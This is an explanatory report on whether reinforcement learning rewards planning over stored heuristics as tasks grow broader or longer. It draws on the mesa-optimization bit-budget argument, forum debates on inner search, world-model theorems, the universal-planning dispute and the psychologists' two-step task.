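# When planning beats heuristics: the effect of task breadth and task length on what training rewards

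## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in a setting such as a game, a simulated robot body or a software project, and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations. The agent's *policy* is whatever maps its situation to its next action, however the mapping works inside. The *training distribution* is the set of tasks the agent trains on and how often each one comes up.

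Training of this kind can produce policies that choose actions in very different ways. One policy may plan, working out where each available action would lead and taking the best one, while another may use heuristics, or ready-made responses. According to one claim, whether training rewards planning more than heuristics depends largely on the tasks. Heuristics earn as much reward as planning on tasks that are narrow and short, but planning earns more on tasks that are broad or long.

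### What reward can separate

Reward depends on what an agent does. If two policies take the same actions on every training task, they collect the same reward, and the reward signal gives neither an advantage, however much they differ internally. The same is true of policies that take different actions but reach the same score.

In tic-tac-toe, for example, simple rules are enough for perfect play, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an early argument that diverse tasks favour learned search. A program that searches through every continuation also plays perfectly, so searching brings it no extra reward. Training might still favour either rules or search for other reasons, such as a bias toward programs that are simple to describe or fast to run.

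When the rules and the searching program tie in this way, reward favors neither, so training could produce either one. Policies that tie in training can still perform differently afterwards. On a larger board, for example, the tic-tac-toe rules may be useless, while the searching program needs only the new rules of play and enough computing time.

### Planners, heuristics and the scale between them

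A *planner* is a system that, while acting, compares possible courses of action by their predicted consequences for a goal. A *heuristic* is a stored rule that maps a situation to an action without comparing consequences while acting. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) illustrate the difference with an automated taxi. A rule-following taxi brakes when it detects brake lights ahead. A planning taxi brakes because it predicts that the car in front will slow down and that no other available action will avoid a collision. On a dry road the two behave alike. When it rains, the planning taxi only needs a new estimate of how well its brakes work, and every decision that depends on that estimate changes too. Somebody has to rewrite many of the rule-following taxi's rules to get the same result.

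A planner needs both *search* and a *world model*. Search means generating candidate actions or plans and comparing them before choosing one. A world model is an internal way of predicting what each action will lead to. A system can have a world model without being much of a planner. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski gives the example of a guided missile, which can use a simple world model to track its target but steer by a fixed formula, without comparing alternatives.

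Planner and heuristic are best understood as the ends of a scale. A thermostat sits at the heuristic end, since it turns the heating on whenever the room is colder than the set temperature. A conventional chess program sits at the planning end, since it generates many moves and replies and evaluates where they lead before it plays. A trained neural network could sit almost anywhere on the scale. One that plays chess might use thousands of stored rules, compare alternatives, or combine the two by using rules to propose a few candidate moves and a short search to pick among them. An observer who sees only the positions and the chosen moves can't tell which method it uses just from the fact that it plays well.

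In *amortised planning*, a network learns to output directly what a planner would have chosen, so it doesn't need to search when it acts. By the definitions above, such a network uses heuristics, even if they are very good ones, although planning took place during training.

### The reward gap and its budget

The *reward gap* is the expected reward of the best planner minus that of the best set of heuristics, at the same model size, training and running cost. In symbols, suppose task *i* comes up with probability pᵢ and policy π earns Rᵢ(π) on it. The expected reward of π is then

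J(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(π),

and for a budget B the gap is

gap(B) = (highest J of any planner within B) − (highest J of any set of heuristics within B).

The definition needs a budget, because without one the gap can never be above zero. For any planner, a table could list the action it would take after every possible history of observations (or the probabilities of each action, if it sometimes chooses at random). An agent that only looks up the current history in this table compares nothing while acting, so it is purely heuristic, yet it behaves exactly like the planner on every task and earns the same.

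Russell and Norvig use such a table to describe any agent, then explain why nobody could build one for a serious problem. They estimate that a table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, a number with 155 digits. Even with a learning mechanism, finding the right value for each entry would take forever.

A positive reward gap therefore always means that either the necessary rules do not fit in the model or training is too short to find them. Limited computing time can also make the gap negative, because a planner needs computation for every decision and a rule needs almost none. If an action is due within a millisecond, a decent rule may beat a planner that has had no time to compare options. An experiment that gives the planner more memory or computing time than its rival does not measure the reward gap cleanly, since some of the difference in score may come from the extra resources.

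### Breadth: 200 routes and 1,000 mazes

*Breadth* is the number of tasks in the training distribution that need different behaviour. In a toy example, an agent earns 1 for getting out of a maze and 0 for failing, every maze needs its own route, and the agent's memory holds 200 routes. The agent scores 100% if it trains on one maze, but only 20% if it trains on 1,000 equally likely mazes, because it can store routes for just 200 of them.

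A route-finder of the same size reads the map of whatever maze it is in and works out a path. It scores 100% in both cases, so the reward gap is zero with one maze and 80 percentage points with 1,000. For N equally likely mazes, the gap is zero up to N = 200 and 1 − 200/N above that, which gives 50 points at 400 mazes and 98 points at 10,000.

The example does have its assumptions built in, and real training may not satisfy them.

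- **The mazes are equally likely.** Suppose instead that 200 common mazes account for 95% of training. Storing those routes earns 95%, and the gap is 5 points even if a million rare mazes make up the rest. A long tail of unusual tasks adds little to the gap if the agent almost never meets them.
- **No single rule covers many mazes.** In a maze whose walls all connect, keeping one hand on the wall leads from the entrance to the exit. That is one heuristic, it compares nothing, and it solves any number of such mazes. It also takes detours, so a reward for speed would open the gap again.
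- **The route-finder fits the budget and training can find it.** The example simply grants this. For a real network it is an empirical question, and a gap means only that reward would favour a planner if training came across one.

As I read the arithmetic, if one rule, such as wall-following, solves a thousand tasks, those tasks have a breadth of one for the purpose of comparing planning with heuristics. The assumption to watch is therefore how many of the tasks a single rule can solve.

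*Meta-learning* goes further by training a system across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one while doing it. In the maze example, this would mean taking away the map and changing the maze every time, so that stored routes are useless and the agent has to explore. A general rule for exploring might still do well, so meta-learning rules out memorised answers but not heuristics. For agents built on language models, which act by writing text and calling software tools, breadth comes from the supply of *environments*: the simulated settings, tools and graders in which a model attempts its training tasks.

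### Length, and how far ahead an agent must look

Making a task longer increases the number of cases much faster than adding mazes one at a time. With three choices at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible action sequences. With twenty steps, there are about 3.5 billion.

Without planning, the number of attempts and the amount of memory an agent needs depend on the task. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves a worst case for settings without chance. If exactly one sequence of actions earns reward and nothing along the way hints at it, a learner must try about half of all the sequences to have an even chance of finding it. With three choices at each of ten steps, that is roughly 29,500 attempts. Storing the winning sequence takes only ten entries of memory if the setting is the same every time.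 If the setting varies or responds to the agent, storage becomes a problem because the agent needs a stored response for each of the many situations it might face. A planner with an accurate world model can compare sequences internally instead of trying each one, but this takes computation.

*Task length* is how many steps, or how much skilled human time, a task takes. *Look-ahead depth* is how many steps ahead an agent must foresee consequences to choose well now. The depth cannot exceed the number of steps remaining but can be far smaller, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how much planning a task rewards.

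Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that shows the difference clearly. A language model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. At every turn it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task can go on for thousands of steps, but the model never has to look ahead, because the words it receives are the plan. It may well fail by making a mistake in the lookup or the addition, but comparing alternative futures would not help it, because there are none worth comparing.

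Ordinary benchmarks show the same pattern, though less completely. Laidlaw and colleagues computed exact solutions for 155 game and gridworld tasks of 10 to 200 steps each. They then estimated how many steps of exhaustive look-ahead an agent would need to identify the best next action, if it judged the position at the end of each sequence by playing randomly from there. For most tasks, this number was far below the task's full length. In about two-thirds of the tasks, it was enough to choose, at every step, the action after which random play did best on average. This suggests that many seemingly long tasks reward very little deliberate comparison of plans, although later steps can still matter, since random play to the end picks up some late consequences. None of the 155 tasks involved chance, so the finding may not hold for tasks that do.

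"Horizon" has two other meanings that could cause confusion. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. It distinguishes this from how much text a model can process at once and from whether a system retains information between sessions. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A rising time horizon shows that models can complete longer tasks, but not whether they do so by planning further ahead or by making fewer mistakes per step.

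### The three premises

The claim that broad and long training favours planners comes down to three premises:

1. On narrow, short tasks, the best set of heuristics earns as much as the best planner.
2. As breadth grows, a reward gap opens in the planner's favour.
3. As task length grows, a reward gap opens in the planner's favour.

The first claim is hard to dispute for tasks as small as tic-tac-toe, but how large a task can get before the claim fails is an open question. The second depends on how much the tasks have in common that a simple rule could exploit. The third looks the weakest as stated, because a task can be long without requiring foresight. It is more plausible for tasks in which early choices constrain later ones, or which keep producing situations that no stored rule covers. In the latter case, one long task has a similar effect to a broad set of tasks.

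The premises matter most to people who want AI systems with limited goals, such as a system that books a flight and then has no further goal. If narrow training gives planning no advantage, developers might be able to limit a system's abilities by limiting its tasks. If training on a broad range of long tasks rewards general planners, developers who want capable agents will be selecting for systems that can pursue a goal in situations they weren't trained for, and any mistake in the goal will carry over to those situations.

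A planner may still have a limited goal. The route-finder compares many paths but only tries to reach the exit of the maze. The planning taxi can reach any address in the city but aims only for the one its passenger gave. How a system chooses its actions is separate from how much it is trying to achieve, so a reward gap in favour of planners would not by itself mean that training rewards far-reaching goals.

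## Formal arguments that breadth and length favour planning

In the maze example, a route-finder did better than stored routes because the agent ran out of memory for the routes. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar result with a model that counts training effort instead of memory. They measure this effort in bits of optimization, where one bit halves a set of candidate policies. Ten bits pick out one policy in about a thousand, and twenty bits one in about a million.

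"Risks from Learned Optimization" supposes that any level of performance takes some minimum number of bits of optimization power, which can come from two places. Training can tune the agent's responses in advance, or it can build a learned optimizer (a *mesa-optimizer*) that searches for good actions while the agent runs. An agent with a learned optimizer is a planner, or close to one.

### A budget of bits

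Training has P bits to spend, a number roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The agent will face N different task instances, and each needs a completely different policy. An optimizer that adds x bits to whichever instance the agent is facing costs f(x) bits to build. Training spreads whatever is left over the N instances, so each instance receives

(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no bigger than P. Tuning done in advance has to be shared out among all the instances. The optimizer works on one instance at a time, so it brings all of its x bits to each.

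For example, suppose P = 1,000,000 and f(x) = 1,000x², which are invented values that make each extra bit of search use more of the budget than the last. The best x is then N/2,000, up to a maximum of about 31.6, where the optimizer uses the whole budget.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits per instance, best mix | Bits per instance, no optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
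| 20,000 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60,000 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| 200,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 5 |

With 20,000 instances, training uses 100,000 bits to produce an optimizer that contributes 10 bits to each instance. The other 900,000 bits go to tuning, which adds 45 bits per instance, for a total of 55. With 60,000 instances, training uses 900,000 bits on the optimizer and 100,000 on tuning. Tuning then adds less than 2 bits per instance, and the optimizer contributes nearly all of the total.

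The optimizer's advantage over pure tuning is x − f(x)/N. This doesn't depend on P, so an optimizer does better whenever N is larger than f(x)/x, the training needed to build it per bit of x. More training does not let heuristics catch up if the number of tasks grows along with it. With 3,000,000 bits and 60,000 instances, the totals are 65 bits with an optimizer and 50 without, the same 15-bit lead as before.

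More bits do not always bring more reward, however. Suppose that every instance needs 30 bits to succeed and that further bits are useless. Tuning alone can then cover up to 33,333 instances, so the reward gap is zero up to that number. At 100,000 instances, tuning alone can cover only a third of them, while the optimizer's 31.6 bits are enough for every one. But if each instance needs 100 bits, an optimizer of this strength adds little, since the best mix covers about 10,260 instances, against 10,000 for tuning alone. Breadth opens a large gap only if the search that fits in the agent is strong enough to supply most of the bits each instance needs.

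The smooth curve also overstates the optimizer's advantage, because it implies that a very weak optimizer requires almost no bits. Real search needs several parts that work together, and as Hubinger and colleagues point out, much of the algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves at all. Adding a fixed start-up requirement of 100,000 bits to the example removes the optimizer's advantage at 20,000 instances and below.

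### When instances have something in common

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a wholly distinct policy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges in a footnote that N is vague, since an environment can be varied in its details and uniform in its broad features, or the reverse. If 60,000 instances fall into 100 families and one policy serves each family, N is effectively 100. Every family gets 10,000 bits of tuning, and the best optimizer adds a fortieth of a bit.

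The x bits in the formula can come from anything that training builds once and that helps with every instance, not just from search. Wall-following qualifies, even though it doesn't compare options. The model therefore supports general machinery over separate tuning for each task, but whether the best general machinery is a planner depends on the tasks.

The model also assumes that f(x), which measures what it takes to build an optimizer of strength x, doesn't depend on N, the number of kinds of instance, because optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter on the forum version of the paper called this plainly false, because many problems that are hard in general become easy once they have a particular structure. Finding the longest path through a network, for example, is hard in general but easy if the network's one-way links never form a loop. An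 efficient optimizer therefore has to contain knowledge about its domain, and f may increase as new kinds of task are added. Hubinger replied that f only has to be roughly independent of N, but the commenter still had the opposite intuition. If f grows in proportion to N, the advantage x − f(x)/N stops growing with breadth and the argument fails.

The same commenter added that search generalises well only if the agent can work out which options it has, what each would lead to and how good that would be. A game-playing program gets most of this information from the rules of the game. An agent in an unfamiliar office or codebase has to learn it, and a planner with a bad world model can do worse than a decent heuristic.

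The paper's second argument, which applies to length as well as breadth, is about compression. A list of turns for one maze gets longer as the maze does, but a general path-finding program stays the same size. If training favours programs with short descriptions, it could produce a program that solves all mazes even when the training data contain only one. Training would then favour the program because it is short, not because it earns more reward, unless the list of turns is too long for the model to store. Compression only helps if the data have shared structure. Hubinger and colleagues say that a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from it, whereas chess has an enormous number of positions and one broad strategy that suits them all (they guess that a network trained to play it well would have to learn something like tree search). So the tasks that favour planning have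 enough in common for one search procedure to solve them all, but are too varied for one simple rule to do so.

### What search costs when the agent runs

The bit-budget model counts the resources needed to build an optimizer but not those needed to run it. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, objects that search uses computation and memory that the network could have used to run a better reactive policy.

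Vendrov's main target is the compression argument. A program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run, and some very short programs would still be running at the end of the universe. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. In gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, the network's design fixes the amount of computation in advance, and training searches for the weights that make the best use of it. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations in each, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. In that setting, a short program has no obvious advantage over a large collection of heuristics.

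An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the computation needed for exhaustive search grows. Suppose a network can use 100 units of computation per decision, predicting the result of one action takes 5 units, and there are three possible actions at each step. Looking two steps ahead takes 3 + 9 = 12 predictions, or 60 units. Looking three steps ahead takes 39 predictions, or 195 units, nearly double the limit. If the consequences that matter are three steps away, the two-step search uses most of the available computation and gives no useful information, whereas a reactive policy could use all 100 units to recognise the situation.

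Hubinger and colleagues had already made a weaker version of this point. They expect that penalising running time would push training towards heuristics worked out in advance, and they speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never an optimizer.

Vendrov accepts that search may still win where a task has few regularities to exploit, such as reinforcement learning in randomised mazes. He also accepts that evolution may have favoured search in humans, because a small genome has to describe a brain, but he doesn't think current training has a comparable bottleneck.

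An extreme example of a task without regularities comes from the comments on the forum version of the 2019 paper. After one commenter said that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, another proposed a game built on SHA256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and the function scrambles the result. The player wins if the final string, in binary, begins with a 1.

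Random play wins half the time. If the scrambled outputs behave like coin flips, a player who computes both outcomes before the last move wins 75% of the time. Looking two moves ahead at the end gives four outcomes to choose from and raises the win rate to about 94%, and looking three moves ahead raises it to 99.6%. A player therefore needs to think about only the last few of the ten moves to play almost perfectly. A rule that computes nothing ahead would need a pattern in the scrambled strings, and the function's designers worked hard to leave none. The first commenter replied that the claim was about "realistic" tasks, but admitted to not yet having a definition of them. Much of the disagreement stems from that missing definition, because realistic tasks have many regularities and nobody has measured how extensive they are.

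A few days after Vendrov's post, John Wentworth (2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that good search uses constraints to rule out whole classes of plan at once, rather than enumerating plans and ranking them. Somebody planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, first checks their calendar, because free time is the tightest constraint, and then picks a shop near where they will be.

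The shortcuts that make this possible can themselves come from a general method, such as dropping some of the constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide. If we ignore the roads, the shortest path between two cities is a straight line, and A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can use the length of that line to decide which partial routes to extend first. Search also breaks into smaller searches of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might go through Sacramento, and the procedure that finds the whole route can find each part. Both features mean that search needs less computation than my figure of 195 units, and both let the same procedure serve many goals.

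Vendrov called the first of these a strong reason to expect networks to learn something like A*, and said the post had shifted his view substantially. He thought the second applied only to networks that can run the same computation repeatedly, which the transformers behind language models did not do. That restriction matters less now, because a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts feeds its own output back in at every step and can therefore perform many more serial steps than a single pass through the network allows.

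Vendrov still objected to the compression argument. He argued that overparametrised networks generalise because training favours weights that are small in total, which is different from favouring a short description. If trained networks had short descriptions, he said, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they manage about 2 before performance collapses. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that the two kinds of simplicity may be nearly equivalent and that a twofold reduction is already a lot. Vendrov agreed that he would change his mind if the two were equivalent.

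Thane Ruthenis raised a point that Wentworth conceded he had missed. Agents in the real world often meet situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and if failure is fatal, they are under direct pressure to solve problems in general. This is the bit-budget argument with a very large N. It rests on what earns reward rather than on compression, so it doesn't depend on which kind of simplicity gradient descent prefers. But it has the same weakness as the model, because a general rule may also handle new situations well.

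### The dispute over the word "search"

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. Vendrov considers a program more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before answering. Gradient descent and A* are central examples, and a thermostat is the standard non-example. He considers human problem-solving not very search-like, since people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstraction and analogy. Wentworth defines a general-purpose search process as anything that takes in a problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it, which makes human problem-solving a prime example, however few candidates a person considers.

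Some readers objected to the broad definition. One thought it would include lookup tables, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. Oliver Sourbut gave a harder case, a formula based on inverting a matrix that finds the best-fitting line through any set of data points. It solves a wide range of problems and returns the best answer without ever considering a second line. Sourbut preferred to call the formula a powerful heuristic and keep "search" for processes that weigh proposals, even if a skilled searcher sometimes needs only one. The commenter TurnTrout suggested "general-purpose planning" as a better name for what Wentworth had in mind, then worried that this term had misleading associations too. *Searching for Search*, a post from November 2022, says that the field does not really know what search is.

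This report defines a planner as a system that compares courses of action by their predicted consequences, which is closer to Vendrov's and Sourbut's definitions than to Wentworth's. The choice of definition affects which view a result supports. If a trained network went almost straight to a good plan for nearly any goal, Wentworth would count it as a success for search, while Vendrov could count it as a success for something else, even if they agreed entirely about how the network works.

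### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

More recent work examines what information a capable agent must have, whatever method it uses. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, the agent sees which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other.

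The agent receives goals made of sub-goals that it must reach in order. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To choose well, it has to judge which option is more likely to work.

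The agent's *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, its probability of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the highest probability possible. Apart from this bound on the failure rate, the theorem assumes only that the agent never chooses at random. It therefore covers any architecture and any training method. The agent must be this competent across a wide range of goals, however, so the theorem concerns breadth as well as length.

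Theorem 1 states that for n > 1, somebody who can observe only the agent's choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If an action leads from one state to another with true probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.37 at n = 5, 0.11 at n = 50 and 0.03 at n = 500. The bound at n = 5 is nearly useless, because an estimate of 0.13 or 0.87 would satisfy it, but the bound at n = 500 guarantees a close estimate. Depth matters so much that even an agent with δ = 0.9 has to encode the same probability to within 0.10 if it meets that modest standard at n = 500.

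The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button in a certain room opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent's goal is to press the button ten times and have the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these alternatives. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 2, which succeeds about 62% of the time, and "at most k" when k is 3, which succeeds about 65% of the time. The switch at 3 gives an estimate of 0.25 for the door's probability. With 100 presses, the switch comes at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the full table of probabilities, which is a world model in the usual reinforcement learning sense.

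Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, an agent whose goals must all come true straight after its first action. Even perfect behaviour by such an agent reveals nothing about any transition probability, because the agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the choices give no information about them. Together the two theorems fit the idea that narrow, short tasks require an agent to know little.

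Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the depth from 10 to 100 cut the best agents' error from 0.066 to 0.032, but raising it to 600 cut the error only to 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's error bound worthless, so the method worked better than the theorem guarantees.

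These agents were model-based, however. Each learned an explicit table of probabilities and used that table to compute its choices. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a world model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it does not test whether a world model forms in an agent built without one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of the original restrictions. The result now covers environments in which the agent cannot see the true state. It also covers agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could answer every bet by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The bound is looser for agents that randomise. At depth 101, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes also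 showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas the original bets combine an enormous number of possible sequences. With these simpler goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

In the hidden-state proof, the agent only has to pick the better bet at the start. After that, the best policy for these goals is to move at random. Planning a route would not help, because there is no time limit and a random walk in a finite, connected environment eventually reaches every state. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The goals also refer to true states that the agent may never observe, so it can succeed without knowing it. If they referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

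Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The bets illustrate the difference. The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. For ten repetitions, an agent could store a switching point for each combination, look up the relevant one, take the first action it indicates and then wander at random. It would pass all of these tests, and its table would contain the world model. But it would never predict a consequence or compare two plans while acting, so it would be a set of heuristics.

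Both theorems imply that an agent can't become good at a broad range of distant goals while staying ignorant of how its environment works, but neither establishes a reward gap between planners and heuristics. Because heuristics must also contain that information, the theorems weaken the objection that a planner's world model is a large extra burden. They don't remove it, since information scattered through thousands of rules may take less computation to use than a model that an agent can run forwards. A 2026 theorem on planners and imitators compares the two approaches more directly.

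### Universal plans: how big must the table be?

If a complete enough table can match a planner, the main issue is the table's size. Robotics researchers argued about this in the late 1980s. Marcel Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner should work out in advance how a robot should react in every situation it could meet on the way to a goal. The robot would then only have to classify its current situation and react. If something unexpected happened, such as a block falling off a stack, it could respond without replanning. Today this would be called a form of amortised planning.

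Matthew Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*, objected that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of sensors. A robot with 20 yes-or-no sensors can be in about a million situations, and one with 300 sensors can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Clever encoding would rarely shrink a table that lists an action for every situation. With two possible actions, the 20-sensor robot has about 2 to the power of a million possible tables, and a counting argument shows that hardly any of them can be described in much less than a million bits.

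David Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that useful behaviour is not an arbitrary table. His program Blockhead solved a block-stacking problem with a fairly small fixed circuit by attending to a few blocks at a time. Its rules referred to blocks by their role, such as the block it was currently looking at, rather than by name, so the same rules worked for any number of arrangements. Chapman's reply amounts to denying an assumption that the bit-budget model made thirty years later, that every instance needs a wholly distinct policy. His program is compatible with Ginsberg's count, which holds for the typical table, but it shows that the tables people care about may not be typical.

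Later work moved the argument from arbitrary tables to planning problems. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) asked whether a universal plan could be both small and fast, meaning that its size and time per decision grow only polynomially with problem size. They proved that no such plan can meet even a weak standard of completeness across planning problems in general unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. For a restricted class of problems, they found that plans that make some random choices can be small, fast and complete.

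The general result holds only when space and time are both limited. The plan can be a table that lists every situation if space is unlimited, or a short program that runs a planner from scratch before each action if time is unlimited.

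## The two-step task: planning that earns no extra reward

The two-step task is much smaller than the problems in the dispute over universal plans, which had far too many situations to list. It has three screens with two options on each, and psychologists use it to tell whether people plan or act from habit. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task with 17 participants, who each played 201 rounds.

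Each round starts with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The 70% outcome is called a *common transition* and the 30% outcome a *rare* one. Each coloured screen then offers two more options, and the one the player picks pays either some money or nothing. The four final options have different chances of paying, which drift slowly from round to round but stay between 25% and 75%.

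### What a rare transition reveals

A habit learner, or *model-free* learner, keeps a running value for each of A and B. After each round, it raises the value of the option it chose if it won and lowers it otherwise. It learns, but it counts as a heuristic because it never predicts where an option will lead. A planner, or *model-based* learner, keeps values for the four final options and recalculates the values of A and B each round from where they lead. The two agents behave identically on the coloured screens, so they can differ only in the first choice.

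Suppose every value starts at 0.5, a win counts as 1, and each agent moves a value halfway towards the latest outcome. Each agent picks A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition and wins. The habit learner raises A's value to 0.75, leaves B's at 0.5 and picks A again. The planner raises the value of the winning blue option to 0.75. It then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. It switches to B because B usually leads to the blue screen.

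| Last round | Habit learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, no win | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, win | repeat | switch |
| Rare transition, no win | switch | repeat |

The participants showed signs of both patterns. Daw and colleagues modelled each person's choices as a weighted average of the two agents' values, with a *planning weight* of 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure habit learner. The median weight was 0.39.

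### What the first choice is worth

The task can therefore detect planning, but planning earns no extra reward. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated both agents and tuned each to win as often as it could. The planner won 55.7% of rounds and the habit learner 55.8%, a difference well within chance. An agent that picked A or B at random, and learned only on the coloured screens, did about as well. Picking at random on every screen wins 50% of rounds.

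A rough calculation shows how little planning can add. If each payoff chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%, the best option on the better coloured screen pays off about 13 percentage points more often, on average, than the best option on the other. An agent that knew all four chances would reach the better screen 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Its gain over the coin toss would be 0.2 × 13 points, or fewer than 3 wins per 100 rounds. A real planner has to estimate the chances from wins and losses, so it gets only part of this gain, and the habit learner gets part of it too.

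In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) tested whether planning still earned no extra reward when they varied how fast the agents learned and how randomly they chose. For each combination of these settings, they measured how reward changed as the planning weight rose from 0 to 1. Across 1,000 sets of drifting payoffs, the average change was close to zero for every combination. Two variants of the task from other laboratories gave much the same result, except that in one of them planning slightly helped agents that learned slowly and chose with little randomness.

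If planning earns nothing extra, practice gives people no reason to do more of it. In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019) gave 20 people five training sessions on the task and found no substantial change in how much they relied on planning. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if planning earns no extra reward. It doesn't explain why people plan on this task at all. Kool and colleagues suggest that people bring a belief that planning helps from everyday life, where it presumably helps more often.

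*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) used a version of the two-step task with 75/25 transitions and found no evidence of planning in patients with brain damage or in the comparison groups. All the groups still made the better first choice more often than chance.

### Five changes that make planning pay

Kool and colleagues then looked for the features that were holding the planner back. They found five and changed each of them.

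| Feature | Original | Changed | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of payoff chances | 25% to 75% | 0% to 100% | The average difference between two options doubles, from 1/6 to 1/3 |
| Typical drift per round | 2.5 points | 20 points | Habits have less time to catch up |
| Transitions | 70/30 | certain | The planner always reaches the screen it aims for |
| Options on each coloured screen | two | one | The worse screen no longer has a good second option to fall back on |
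| Payoff | win or nothing | points equal to the option's value | One visit shows what an option is worth |

More drift helps only up to a point. When payoffs change too fast, the last round's payoffs barely predict the next round's, so the planner has no reliable information to plan with.

Each of these changes did little by itself. Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations and found that the full set made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong as in the original task. That multiplier exaggerates the improvement because the original link was almost zero. But the five changes clearly strengthen one another. One reason, judging by the earlier arithmetic, is that the wider range of payoffs and the certain transitions multiply each other's effect. For an agent that knows every payoff, the first choice is worth about 2.7 points more than a coin toss in the original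 task. Widening the range of payoffs raises this to 5.3 points, then making the transitions certain raises it to 13, and removing the second-screen choice raises it to 17.

When transitions are certain, experimenters can't tell the two agents apart. If A always leads to pink, a habit learner's value for A is the value of the pink screen. Kool and colleagues therefore used a design with two starting screens, each showing a different pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Suppose a player flies a ship from the first pair to the red planet and finds that the planet now gives a large reward. If the next round shows the second pair, the planner immediately picks the ship that goes to the red planet. The habit learner's value for that ship hasn't changed since it last flew it.

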